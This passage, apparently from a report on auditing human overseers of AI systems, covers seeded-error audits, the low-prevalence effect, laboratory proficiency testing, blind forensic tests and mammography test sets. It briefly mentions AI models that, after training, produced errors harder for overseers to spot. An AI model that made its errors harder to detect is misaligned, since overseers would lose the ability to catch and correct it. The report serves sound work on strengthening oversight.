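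*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not consistently change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average increase in the evidence people needed may be somewhat exaggerated, though its direction was very consistent.

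Part of this shift is reasonable, since the best threshold for objecting rises as errors become rarer. But people appear to adjust to how often errors occur without giving enough weight to the harm a missed error can do. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes another explanation, that people's thoughts drift from the task more often when there is little to find.

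Under either explanation, planting errors should help, because reviewers then see errors more often. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* with students who searched for a T or an O among similar-looking letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. In one experiment, 81 students did the task with and without 50 extra displays that always contained a target. Their detection rate in the ordinary displays rose from 68.7% to 74.4% with the extra ones mixed in, and false alarms stayed very rare.

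The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. One letter made up 80% of the planted targets, and its detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The other letter's rate rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had met most often, which may explain these results. An agency that plants only misquoted dates might therefore train its referees to look for wrong dates without making them better at noticing a missing doctor's letter. Searching for letters on a screen is much simpler than reviewing case files, so these results justify caution but don't prove what referees would do.

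More detection can also come with more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had people search for simulated tumours under two schemes requiring equal work. In one, two people viewed each image independently. In the other, one person viewed each image, and the time saved was used to show planted tumours, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people who saw planted tumours caught more real targets but also raised more false alarms, so their d′ was about the same. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial viewers, too few to rule out a modest gain. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial.

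Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback after every case, probably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped even without feedback, but that accuracy was higher when people received feedback on the planted cases only. This supports the airport practice of telling screeners about planted images they have missed.

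A seeded-error audit therefore changes the performance it measures. If an AI system is wrong in 1% of cases and an auditor seeds errors in another 3%, overseers meet errors four times as often, and their score reflects how they work at that higher rate. Chen and Howe note that the benefit of a short burst of frequent targets wears off over a few dozen cases. An organisation that seeded errors for the month before an inspection and then stopped could report a detection rate that its overseers no longer reached. Seeding errors all the time avoids this problem because overseers are then tested under their normal working conditions.

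### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Seeding can also give an estimate of how many real errors reviewers have missed, which ordinary records can't supply. Software engineers worked out the method in the 1970s to judge how many faults remained in a program. They planted known faults, asked testers to look for faults of any kind, and compared how many of each kind the testers found:

total real errors ≈ real errors found × seeds planted ÷ seeds found

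Suppose an auditor seeds 40 errors in a month's worth of AI drafts, and the overseers catch 30 of them along with 15 real errors. They caught three quarters of the seeded errors. If they caught the same share of the real ones, the drafts contained about 20 real errors (15 ÷ 0.75), and about five went undetected.

This calculation assumes that seeded and real errors are equally easy to find. If the overseers in the example caught only half of the real errors, there were 30 and they missed 15, three times the estimate. The airport's screeners did better on planted weapons than on real ones, so the assumption can fail in practice. If there are 100 real errors and overseers catch 90% of seeds but only 79% of real errors, the formula would put the total at about 88 and the number missed at nine, when they actually missed 21.

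The count of real errors found also needs checking, because an overseer may reject a correct draft. If five of the 15 rejected drafts were correct, the estimated total falls from 20 to about 13. Someone with time and expertise has to review each rejection before it goes into the formula.

### A procedure for AI review

An auditor applying the method to AI review would begin with a library of real past errors, each with a confirmed ground truth. These can come from appeals, complaints and overseers' own corrections. But somebody noticed those errors, so they are probably easier to catch than the ones that remain undetected. To find harder errors, experts can reopen a random sample of approved cases and review them with far more time than the original overseer had. The library should cover the full range of errors and not just the convenient ones, given what Becker and colleagues found about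 targets that nobody planted. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, similarly advised airports to use a large library whose items represent what screeners need to detect.

The auditor then has to make the seeded errors as hard to catch as real ones. It can help to run a trial in which reviewers outside the audit check a mixture of real past errors and newly written ones. The auditor then drops any new error that they find much more easily than the real ones. In 2000, the US Federal Aviation Administration planned a similar test for airport images. Monichetti and Snyder's *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* sets out a comparison of screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on real threats, planted ones, and stored images of whole bags with a threat inside.

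An auditor can plant an error either by inserting a complete old case with the names changed or by altering the AI's draft in a current case, for example by deleting its reference to a doctor's letter. Old cases are safer because no decision depends on them, and they suit radiologists or caseworkers who receive files from elsewhere. They wouldn't work for a Nevada referee, who would know at once that they had never held the hearing, so the auditor would have to alter current drafts instead.

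Like the airport screeners, overseers should know that some cases are seeded but not which ones. Laboratories similarly distinguish declared samples, which staff know to be tests, from blind ones, which look like ordinary work. The auditor has to make sure that details such as file dates, fonts and loading times don't reveal the seeds, and should vary when the seeds appear.

The software must withdraw every seeded error before it can do harm. If an overseer approves a seeded draft, the software should hold it back, explain the error and return the original draft for a fresh review. If the overseer rejects it, the software should record whether they identified the planted error or objected to something else, then return the original too. The fresh review is essential in both cases because the original may contain a real error. Buser and colleagues mention a related danger at airports, where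 screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system has told them there is no planted image. Similarly, an overseer who had come to think of every error as a test might dismiss a real one.

An audit needs error-free controls as much as it needs seeded errors. For each seeded draft, the auditor should insert one prepared in the same way but without a mistake. An overseer who recognises inserted cases by some quirk of formatting and rejects them all will then have a high detection rate and an equally high false-alarm rate. In airport screening, only stored images of whole bags allow such controls, since a bag image the software has not altered is just an ordinary bag. Controls are easier to make with AI drafts, because the auditor can reword a sentence without changing its meaning.

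Finally, auditors need to replace the library regularly, because overseers will remember striking cases and tell each other about them. The AI system also changes, and if a new version makes errors that are harder to spot, as the models did after training in Wen and colleagues' experiments, the old library will be too easy. If the detection rate approaches 100%, the auditor should replace the easiest seeds before concluding that overseers have improved.

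Once seeding is in place, managers can use it to test working conditions. EU rules limit screeners to 20 minutes at the X-ray screen before a break or a change of task. Buser's thesis describes a four-month field study in which screeners at a European airport worked for up to an hour from a separate room. Their detection rate fell over time only when they had to inspect many images per minute. An agency could likewise use seeded drafts to test whether referees miss more errors with a target of ten minutes per ruling than with a target of thirty.

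### Data labelling and code review

Companies that pay people to label images or text for training AI systems have used versions of this method for years. They often hide test questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and exclude workers who get too many wrong. The test questions tend to have clear answers so that nobody can dispute the result. They are therefore good for catching people who click at random, but much less useful for identifying who can handle a difficult case. Workers who see the same questions repeatedly can also learn to recognise them.

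In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI used planted errors to study code review. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as though they had found it during a review. The researchers used these bugs and descriptions to train and test CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors who were paid to review code. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer problems that did not exist.

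The models in that study are long out of date, but its approach to ground truth is still useful because the researchers tested CriticGPT on mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself as well as on inserted bugs. Inserted bugs are convenient because their exact location is known, but a bug that someone writes to be subtle may be quite unlike the mistakes a model makes. An auditor of AI review would do well to use both kinds of error.

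### Risks to the public and to staff

In airport screening, a planted weapon exists only in the X-ray image, so nobody can carry it onto a plane. A seeded error in a benefits ruling, however, could cost someone a month's income if the software failed to withdraw it. The best protection is to copy the airport's design by altering only what the overseer sees on the screen and leaving the original draft in the official record. If the software crashes, the agency still has the draft it would have had without the audit.

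This doesn't remove every risk. An overseer who has just read a false statement about a claimant may carry it into the fresh review, so where possible a colleague who never saw the seeded version should do that review. The extra work also delays claimants who are waiting for money, so an agency could reasonably exempt urgent cases. Live seeding is unsuitable for some work. A doctor who sees a false warning of internal bleeding may begin treatment before the software can withdraw the warning. In such settings the auditor should use finished cases, though these may feel less like real work.

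The potential harm from seeding errors has to be weighed against the harm from errors that go undetected because nobody tests the overseers. If an agency seeds 100 drafts a year, delays each by half an hour, and learns that its referees miss half of all omitted documents, the claimants as a group are probably better off, provided the agency acts on what it learns. If it only publishes the number in an annual report, it exposes people to risk without benefiting them.

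Staff may object that their employer is deceiving them. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted tumours because they thought it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. Being open about the programme needn't ruin it, since the airport's screeners knew about the planted images and still missed some. An employer can announce the seeding, explain who will see the results, and agree the rules with staff representatives beforehand, while keeping the individual seeds secret. This is weaker than individual consent, because few employees can refuse a condition of their job, but it does mean that staff know about the tests before they can fail one.

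Punishment is a more serious threat to trust, and it also threatens the measurement. An overseer who loses pay for every missed seed has a strong reason to reject anything doubtful, which will look like improvement if the score ignores false alarms. An employer could also easily punish the wrong person. In the airport results, a reliability of 0.8 took an average of 214 planted images, and few overseers of AI will see that many in a year. Until they do, an employer has good grounds for using the results to improve training, screens and workloads rather than to discipline individuals.

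Some evidence suggests that staff may come to like the tests. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which baggage screeners said that planted images made the job more engaging. This is probably because little happens on most shifts otherwise. People overseeing an AI system that is nearly always right might also welcome planted errors, provided the feedback after a missed one helps them find the next real error.

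## Proficiency testing in clinical and forensic laboratories

In a proficiency test, an outside body sends cases with known answers to many organisations and scores their replies against a fixed standard. By contrast, an employer that runs its own seeded-error audit picks the errors, marks the answers and decides what to do about anyone who does badly. American medical laboratories have taken proficiency tests for decades under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). As of January 2020, about 36,000 laboratories had to take part, according to the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022).

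### Five samples, three times a year

The current rules are in Part 493 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available online as eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*. A laboratory must enrol in an approved programme for each regulated field in which it works. The programme is run by a private nonprofit organisation or a government body, and in most fields it sends each laboratory at least five samples three times a year.

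For a measured quantity, the laboratory's answer must be within a set margin of a target value, which is often the average of all participants' answers, excluding outliers. The margin for blood glucose is 8% or 6 mg/dL, whichever is larger, so a target of 100 mg/dL allows answers from 92 to 108. To grade an identification, such as which bacterium a sample contains, the programme needs agreement from at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories, or from at least 80% of all participants. Without that agreement, the programme can leave the sample ungraded. A laboratory that names the right bacterium but adds one that isn't there gets half marks, so it can't improve its score by listing every possibility.

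The usual pass mark is 80%, or four samples out of five, under eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*. It is 100% for blood grouping and for checking that donated blood is compatible with a patient's. A laboratory that sends its results late scores zero.

A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, faces action from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces the rules. The first time this happens, CMS may just order training or technical help, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has a poor record, or it can't show that it has dealt with the problem. Otherwise CMS can suspend or limit the laboratory's certificate, or stop its payments from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The laboratory must then wait at least six months and pass two rounds in a row before CMS will consider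 reinstating it.

With only five samples in a round, CLIA's system can easily miss a weak laboratory for a year, though it seldom penalizes a good one by accident. A laboratory that gets each sample right 70% of the time, independently of the others, has a 53% chance of passing any one round and only a 46% chance of failing at least two of the year's three rounds. For a laboratory that gets 95% of samples right, the chance of failing at least two rounds is less than one in 500.

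### Rules against cheating

The samples arrive labelled as tests, so a laboratory can treat them with special care and has a reason to. The main rule requires staff to test them the same way as patients' specimens, and several narrower rules support it.

| Rule | Cheating it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| The staff who usually do the work test the sample along with the regular patient workload | Giving the sample to the best analyst, or setting aside a quiet afternoon for it |
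| Staff test the sample only as many times as they would a patient's | Repeating the test and reporting the average or the most plausible result |
| Laboratories don't discuss results with each other, or between sites, before the reporting deadline | Agreeing on an answer |
| A laboratory doesn't send the sample to another laboratory | Reporting a better laboratory's work as its own |

CMS can revoke a laboratory's certificate for at least a year if the laboratory deliberately sends a proficiency test sample to another laboratory. Honest staff can send one by mistake, because many laboratories routinely send certain patient specimens elsewhere for confirmation but must not do the same with test samples. If staff mistakenly follow their normal written procedure, CMS treats a first offence as improper but not intentional and imposes a lesser penalty.

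The analyst and the laboratory's director also sign a statement that they handled the test samples like any others. This makes cheating riskier, because anyone who gave the samples extra care would be signing a false statement, but an inspector can't tell from the signature how the analyst handled them.

### The cervical-smear test

CLIA normally requires proficiency testing of whole laboratories. It requires testing of individuals only when they read cervical smears (Pap tests), which makes the test for smear readers the closest precedent for testing AI overseers. A trained laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist usually searches each slide first and marks suspicious cells for a pathologist, a specialist doctor. Most slides are normal, so both have to stay alert for a rare and serious abnormality.

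CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009), a proposal to revise the test, traces the test's origin to 1987 articles in The Wall Street Journal that blamed missed cancers on excessive workloads, weak quality control and poorly educated staff. Congress responded by requiring tests of the individuals who read smears, but national testing didn't begin until 2005. The organisers needed an estimated 26,000 slides with agreed diagnoses. The government asked for bids to collect them in 1993 but received none.

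Everyone who reads smears now has to pass once a year. They get ten glass slides and two hours, and put each slide into one of four categories. Three pathologists must have agreed unanimously on the right answer, and a tissue biopsy must have confirmed any slide that shows cancer or a precancerous change. Pathologists score points as follows:

| Correct answer | Answered "unsatisfactory" | Answered "normal" | Answered "low-grade" | Answered "high-grade or cancer" |
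|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory for diagnosis | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal or benign | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-grade abnormality | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| High-grade abnormality or cancer | 0 | −5 | 5 | 10 |

Cytotechnologists get full marks for recognising an abnormality even if they grade it wrongly, because a pathologist will look at the slide after them. The pass mark is 90 out of 100 for both cytotechnologists and pathologists. Someone who gets nine slides right but calls a high-grade slide normal scores 85 and fails.

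This scoring can influence response bias. Suppose a pathologist is sure of nine slides and can't decide whether the tenth is normal or high-grade. Answering "high-grade" guarantees a pass, because the score is 90 even if the slide is normal. Answering "normal" risks a fail. *HSIL+ Responses to NILM Diagnoses* (Crothers et al., 2014) reports an early count in which participants called about 1% of normal slides (13 of 1,321) high-grade or worse, so few participants seem to use this strategy, or few need to.

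Someone who fails takes another ten-slide test within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory must retrain them and have their new slides re-examined until they pass a 20-slide test with a four-hour limit. If they fail that too, they must immediately stop reading smears until they have completed at least 35 hours of further education and passed another 20-slide test.

The share who pass at the first attempt has risen since the test began, as the figures in *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* and CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics* show:

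| Group | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone tested | 91% | 97% |
| Cytotechnologists | 93% | 97% |
| Pathologists working with a cytotechnologist | 90% | 97% |
| Pathologists working without one | 67% | 84% |

Most of the overall rise came early, with the pass rate reaching 97% by 2008, according to CMS's *National Cytology Proficiency Test Results*. People may have become better at reading smears, or better at taking the test. Some of the weakest readers may also have stopped reading them. The number of pathologists tested who worked without a cytotechnologist fell from 468 in 2005 to 183 in 2025, and *Pap proficiency testing* (Crothers, Blond and Chmara, 2014) suggests that the test discouraged members of this group from reading smears. Losing weak readers would protect patients about as well as retraining them, but it would also mean that the higher pass rate partly reflects a change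 in who takes the test.

### What the profession objected to

Laboratory professionals opposed the test from the start. In *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, Birdsong, Howell and colleagues (2006) set out the case against it on behalf of a consortium of professional societies.

Birdsong and colleagues argued that agreement among three experts doesn't make a slide a fair test question. In one workshop, 92% and 94% of participants correctly identified two low-grade slides, but only 67% identified a third that experts had put in the same category. A person's result could therefore depend on which box of slides they got. Birdsong and colleagues wanted programmes to try out every slide on ordinary readers first and drop those that too many got wrong. The regulation still doesn't require this, but the College of American Pathologists, which runs one of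 the approved programmes, uses slides validated in this way, according to *Gynecologic cytology proficiency testing failures* (2011).

They also objected to failing someone over one missed high-grade slide. CMS had chosen the penalty because such a lesion needs immediate follow-up and treatment. That is a good reason to weight the error heavily, but a test with perhaps one or two such slides can't distinguish a careless reader from a good one who made a single mistake. A federal advisory committee recommended using 20 slides and scoring that would no longer fail someone for one miss.

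Another complaint was that readers normally consult colleagues about difficult slides, so the test should assess the laboratory as a team. CMS replied that the law requires it to test individuals. It added that Maryland had tested individuals since the 1990s, and that the results had revealed weak individuals and groups that a laboratory-wide score would probably have hidden. This reply is strong where people often work alone but weaker where a second reader actually sees every doubtful slide.

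The societies also saw no evidence that a reader's skill fades within a year, and wanted a test every five years. In 2009 CMS proposed less frequent tests with more slides and different scoring, but none of those changes is in the current regulation. The House of Representatives twice passed bills to suspend the test or replace it with continuing education, but the Senate didn't act on either.

Consumer groups, by contrast, argued that the test was too easy because it allowed too much time. The law calls for testing under normal working conditions as far as practicable. The regulation lets cytotechnologists read up to 100 slides in a day of at least eight hours, or 12.5 an hour, but the test's time limit works out to five an hour. Two groups sued, and a court agreed with them in 1995. CMS then proposed cutting the time for ten slides from two hours to 45 minutes, and nearly all of the roughly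 760 comments it received opposed the change. An appeals court later allowed the government to keep the original limit if it could justify it. The government argued that the test has more abnormal slides than ordinary work, sometimes with unfamiliar stains, and that few people read 100 slides a day. That is reasonable, but it also means that a pass doesn't show how well someone reads their ninetieth slide on a busy day.

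### Declared and blind tests

Even an unannounced smear test is a declared test rather than a blind one. The cytotechnologist may not know in advance when the examiner will come, but will recognise a box of ten slides and a two-hour limit as a test.

To measure how much difference this makes, a tester has to use the same material in both declared and blind tests. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) did this for measurements of lead in blood in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*. They took portions of up to 72 batches of blood from two states' testing programmes, disguised them as patients' specimens and submitted them to up to 42 laboratories. Because the blood is the same in both tests, a higher error rate on the disguised portions can't be due to harder samples.

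The same design would work for AI oversight. If referees caught 80% of a set of wrong drafts in an announced test, and similar referees caught 60% of the same drafts in their normal queue, the announced test would have overstated everyday detection by 20 percentage points.

### Houston's disguised cases

Crime laboratories also take declared tests to keep their accreditation. When the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) extended its own blind programme to five sections, it said that analysts in every American crime laboratory know when they are taking a declared test. Staff in Houston's quality division first study how each section normally receives evidence, then make up mock cases with known answers, so that each case can arrive by the usual route and look like any other.

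Between 2015 and 2018, the center submitted 973 blind samples. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. They may have suspected others without saying so, but the disguise evidently worked most of the time.

A disguised case also tests the laboratory's whole system, from receiving the evidence to reporting a result, along with the analyst. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes 317 such cases, of which 228 contained alcohol at one of five concentrations and 89 contained none. With both kinds of sample, the center can look for false alarms as well as misses.

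The firearms results depend heavily on how inconclusive answers are scored. Between December 2015 and June 2021, examiners reported on 51 blind cases, making 570 decisions about matters such as whether the same gun had fired two bullets. The center recorded no unsatisfactory results. But in 40.3% of the comparisons where the true answer was a definite yes or no, the examiner called the evidence inconclusive. That may have been the right response to a damaged bullet, but an examiner could also give it to avoid the risk of being wrong, and it's impossible to tell which from the total alone. Someone overseeing an AI system could avoid that risk in a similar way if they can refer every doubtful draft to a supervisor, so a tester should count referrals separately from right and wrong decisions.

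*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law article, presents the programme as a way to calculate the error rates that courts need when weighing forensic evidence. *Daubert* is the Supreme Court decision that made known error rates one test of whether scientific evidence is admissible. Calculating these rates will take many cases. Even if all 51 firearms cases were independent and none contained an error, the true share of cases with an error could be nearly 6%.

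### Whether a good score means good routine work

The most direct evidence comes from smear readers. Keenlyside, Collins and colleagues (1999), in *Do proficiency test results correlate with the work performance of screeners*, re-examined smears from 40,245 women that 81 screeners had already read, about 500 per screener. They scored each screener's everyday work and compared it with their results on two proficiency tests, one with glass slides and one on a computer. CMS describes the correlation as moderate for both tests. People who did better on the test tended to do better at work, but with a moderate correlation, many individuals could still do well on one and badly on the other. Part of the reason is probably that the glass-slide test had only ten slides.

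British results show that a single failure can mean little. Gifford, Green and Coleman's *Evaluation of Proficiency Testing as a Method of Assessing Competence* covers 971 tests of smear readers, who passed 96.4% of them. Of the 63 people who took all seven rounds, seven passed six times but missed an abnormal smear on the seventh. If all 63 had been equally good, with a 3.6% chance of failing each round, about 13 would have failed exactly once. Repeated results were more informative. The scheme also identified three consistently poor performers, according to a presentation by the CDC, the American public health agency.

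It is harder to show that testing improves routine work. *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services* reports that three Ethiopian hospital laboratories failed 40.3% of their test samples in 2020 and 20.6% in 2022. Patients benefited only if the laboratories also improved their everyday methods, and the failure rate could have fallen just because staff took more care with samples labelled as tests.

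Crothers and colleagues, who work for or with the College of American Pathologists, find no solid evidence that the smear test has improved patient care. More than 99% of people pass within three attempts. The rate of invasive cervical cancer in the United States fell slightly between 2006 and 2011, from 6.93 to 6.73 per 100,000 people, but it had been falling since 1975, and better screening methods could explain the decline. CMS argued in 2009 that its inspectors still found significant misdiagnoses when they re-examined slides. Those findings show that a problem remained, but not that the test would fix it. The low failure rate doesn't prove that the test is useless either, because some people may have studied for it and others may have stopped reading smears to avoid it.

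### What carries over to AI oversight

An outside tester would help for the same reason as in medicine. Nevada's state workers judge whether the AI tool their own agency bought is accurate enough, and they have a strong incentive to find that it is. The tester could also give the same 50 drafts to overseers at several agencies that use similar tools, so that an easier caseload at one office could not explain any large differences in their scores.

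Tests of overseers could also use a fixed standard and graded consequences, with some changes. A tester could decide in advance which errors matter most, such as a missing document that reverses a ruling, and give them more weight. But the smear test shows the danger of letting one such error decide the result of a short test while penalizing wrong rejections only lightly. The most useful rule to borrow is the one that applies after a second failure, when a colleague re-examines the person's work while they retrain. This protects claimants without ending anyone's career over a few bad answers.

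The rules against cheating would also need to cover overseers who paste a test case into another AI model and ask what is wrong with it, much as a laboratory might send its test sample to a better laboratory. CLIA's principle that laboratories should treat test samples like patients' samples is a sensible guide. Overseers should have exactly the tools they use on ordinary cases, including a second model if they normally consult one.

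An agreed right answer is harder to get. If CLIA's 80% rule applied to benefits rulings, a tester would often have to leave out cases that call for discretion, and a good score would show only that an overseer can handle the clear ones. Consensus can also be unreliable when the people setting the answer have seen the AI's output. Most caseworkers in the SNAP experiment answered wrongly when the chatbot did, so an answer key based on their majority view could have marked many of the chatbot's errors as correct. Experts should settle the answers from the case file before they see the AI's draft.

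Laboratories also have more stable samples. Glass slides can fade or break, but a high-grade lesion looks much the same as it did twenty years ago. A file of AI drafts, like a library of seeded errors, goes out of date when the AI system changes. A tester could have the current model write new drafts for each round, but experts would have to find the errors in them, and someone would have to check how hard those errors were to catch. Agencies also use different tools, so each test might have only a few participants to share its cost. CLIA requires a programme to have at least ten laboratories for each kind of test it wants to keep offering.

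Even in smear reading, practice changed faster than the law. Birdsong and colleagues complained in 2006 that the scoring reflected outdated advice on treating low-grade and high-grade lesions, and that the test did not account for the computer-assisted screening many laboratories had adopted. The point values they criticised, first published in 1992, are still in the regulation. A law on testing AI oversight would do better to require outside tests and specify what they must measure, but leave the test cases and scoring to a body that can revise them whenever the AI system changes.

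## Test sets and outcome audits in radiology

Breast screening programmes test the people who read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and also track what happens to the women screened. Researchers can therefore compare readers' test scores with their everyday results, much as the European airport compared its screeners' scores with the results of covert tests.

For each woman, a reader decides whether to recall her for further tests or return her to routine screening. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that the reader clears. A specificity of 95% means a false-alarm rate of 5%. Both figures measure how well readers find cancer, which is a different task from catching an AI's mistakes.

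### PERFORMS and BREAST

Every breast screening reader in the United Kingdom must take part in PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). It offers a set of 60 cases twice a year, according to the conference proceedings *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*. Screening centres send in difficult cases, and expert radiologists judge how hard each one is and whether it suits the test, according to the PERFORMS website. A biopsy has confirmed every cancer, and a case counts as normal only if the woman was still free of cancer about three years later.

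The organisers include far more cancers than a reader would see in routine work. Screening in England finds cancer in about nine of every 1,000 women, so 60 ordinary cases would usually contain none. In ten recent PERFORMS sets, 27% of the breasts had cancer.

Readers mark anything suspicious on the image and rate it from 1 (normal) to 5 (malignant), and a rating of 3 or more means recall. They immediately see how their decisions compare with the expert panel's, and later get an anonymous comparison with everyone else who took the test. PERFORMS flags a reader as an outlier if their score is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) below the 25th percentile. Outliers may have to review their practice or take further training. This standard is relative, unlike the fixed pass marks for American laboratories, so if all readers got worse together,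 PERFORMS would flag hardly any of them.

Australia's scheme, BREAST (the BreastScreen Reader Assessment Strategy), dates from 2011 and is mainly for professional development. According to *Radiologist Self-training*, radiologists take a new 60-case set each year, at a workshop or at work, in about two hours. In the set described in *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers*, 20 cases had biopsy-confirmed cancer and 40 were normal, with a clear mammogram two years later. Readers had to locate each cancer and rate their confidence, and could change their answers. A dashboard then showed them how well they had done. *Global Radiomic Features from Mammography for Predicting Difficult-To-Interpret Normal Cases* reports that a lead radiologist can also refer a colleague to take the test.

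Test sets can reveal large differences between people with similar jobs. *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025) reports how 110 readers in six countries, all reading for the same clinical trial, did on 40 difficult cases. The readers found 73.6% of the cancers on average, but individual results ranged from 0% to 100%. Chance widens the range in such a short test, and a reader who found no cancers may have misunderstood the software, but a score that low needed investigating whatever the cause.

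Organisers can also design a test set to correct a particular fault. Unnecessary recalls were increasing, so in October 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set on features that don't need a recall. Among 317 readers who took the ordinary tests before and after it, the recall rate fell significantly. If they also missed more cancers, they may only have become less willing to recall anyone.

### The same cases for readers and an AI

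Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, tested a commercial AI system on the 600 cases from ten PERFORMS sets. The cases were not in its training data. They compared its results with those of 1,258 readers who had taken the tests between 2012 and 2023. The system's developer, Lunit, funded the work but had no part in producing the article.

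| Measure | Average reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breasts with cancer recalled | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Cancers located and recalled | 83.2% | 87.5% |
| Breasts without cancer cleared | 79.2% | 87.4% |

At the developer's recommended threshold, only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Taib and colleagues also reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.942 for the AI and an average of 0.878 for the readers. AUC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography* describes an earlier comparison on 120 PERFORMS cases. The difference in sensitivity was not significant there either, though the AI's sensitivity was lower in that comparison (84% against the readers' 90%).

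The cancers the AI missed matter most for oversight. It failed to locate 13 of the 328 cancers, and human readers also had trouble with those 13, with a median error rate of 62.6%. A reader checking the AI's work would therefore probably miss many of its worst errors even without automation bias.

Other errors should have been easy to correct. Only 9% of readers missed a 17 mm cancer in one breast, but the AI gave it a score of 7, below its recall threshold of 10. The AI gave a score of 15 to a spot behind the nipple that few or no people had marked. A test that scored only whether the AI recalled the breast would count this result as correct, although following the AI's mark could have led to a biopsy in the wrong place.

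### How well test scores match clinical work

Radiologists taking a test know that their mistakes won't harm anyone, and they expect to see many cancers. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to re-read mammograms they had already read in the clinic, along with others that were new to them. On average, the radiologists had done significantly better in the clinic than in the test, and had differed less from one another. A hospital that relied on the test would have underestimated how well its radiologists performed in the clinic and overestimated the differences between them.

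Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found signs of the opposite. They gave each of ten Australian readers 200 cases from that reader's own past work, including cancers the reader had missed. Sensitivity tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, though not significantly so. Soh and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because Gur's radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the test.

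Five of the ten readers could see each woman's earlier mammograms, which readers normally use to spot changes. Their decisions in the test agreed fairly well with their original ones, at 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.69 for the other five, who didn't have the earlier mammograms. Perfect agreement was unlikely, because five other readers who took the same test twice under identical conditions agreed with themselves at only 0.77. Agreement also varied from reader to reader.

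These experiments compare the same images in two settings, but an employer is more likely to ask whether people who do well in the test also do well with different patients at work. Chen, James and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography...*, compared 536 English readers' PERFORMS results with the cancers they had missed at work but a second reader had caught. The correlation was 0.228 and very unlikely to be due to chance. They concluded that the test accurately reflects everyday performance.

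That conclusion is too strong for an individual reader, because a correlation of 0.228 means that test results account for only about 5% of the variation in everyday misses. The true relationship is probably stronger, since each reader misses so few cancers in three years that luck has a large effect on the everyday figure. The everyday figure also leaves out any cancer that both readers missed.

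Outlier flags also seem somewhat informative about readers' clinical work. Between 2013 and 2016, English readers whom PERFORMS had flagged at least once found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in practice, compared with 7.9 for the rest, and recalled about the same share of women. But the two groups' results overlapped widely, and some flagged readers found more cancers than most of their colleagues. A flag therefore justifies reviewing a reader's work, but it is weak grounds for dismissal.

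### Following real patients

English screening services track several outcomes for each reader or for the service as a whole, and some take much longer to collect than others.

| Measure | What it counts | When it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Women recalled, as a share of those screened | At once |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | Cancers confirmed after a recall | After further tests |
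| Positive predictive value | Recalled women who turn out to have cancer | After further tests |
| Discrepant cancers | Cancers that one reader missed and the other caught | After further tests |
| Interval cancers | Cancers diagnosed between screenings, after a clear result | Up to three years later |

None of these measures is much use alone, because a reader could find more cancers simply by recalling more women. The National Health Service (NHS) guidance *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024) therefore plots each reader's recall rate against the cancers they find. Readers who recall fewer women than average and find more cancers don't need to act, but those with a high recall rate should review their false alarms, even if they also find many cancers. Readers discuss these figures at their annual appraisal, and a few may need retraining.

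An audit of a single reader includes few cancers, so its results are hard to interpret. In England, two people read each mammogram, and every reader must be the first reader for at least 1,500 cases a year. Those cases would include only about 14 of the cancers that screening finds. If one reader misses one of these and another misses three, chance could easily explain the difference. Soh and colleagues note that an audit can take years to collect enough data to show whether a reader meets national standards, and years more to show whether they have improved.

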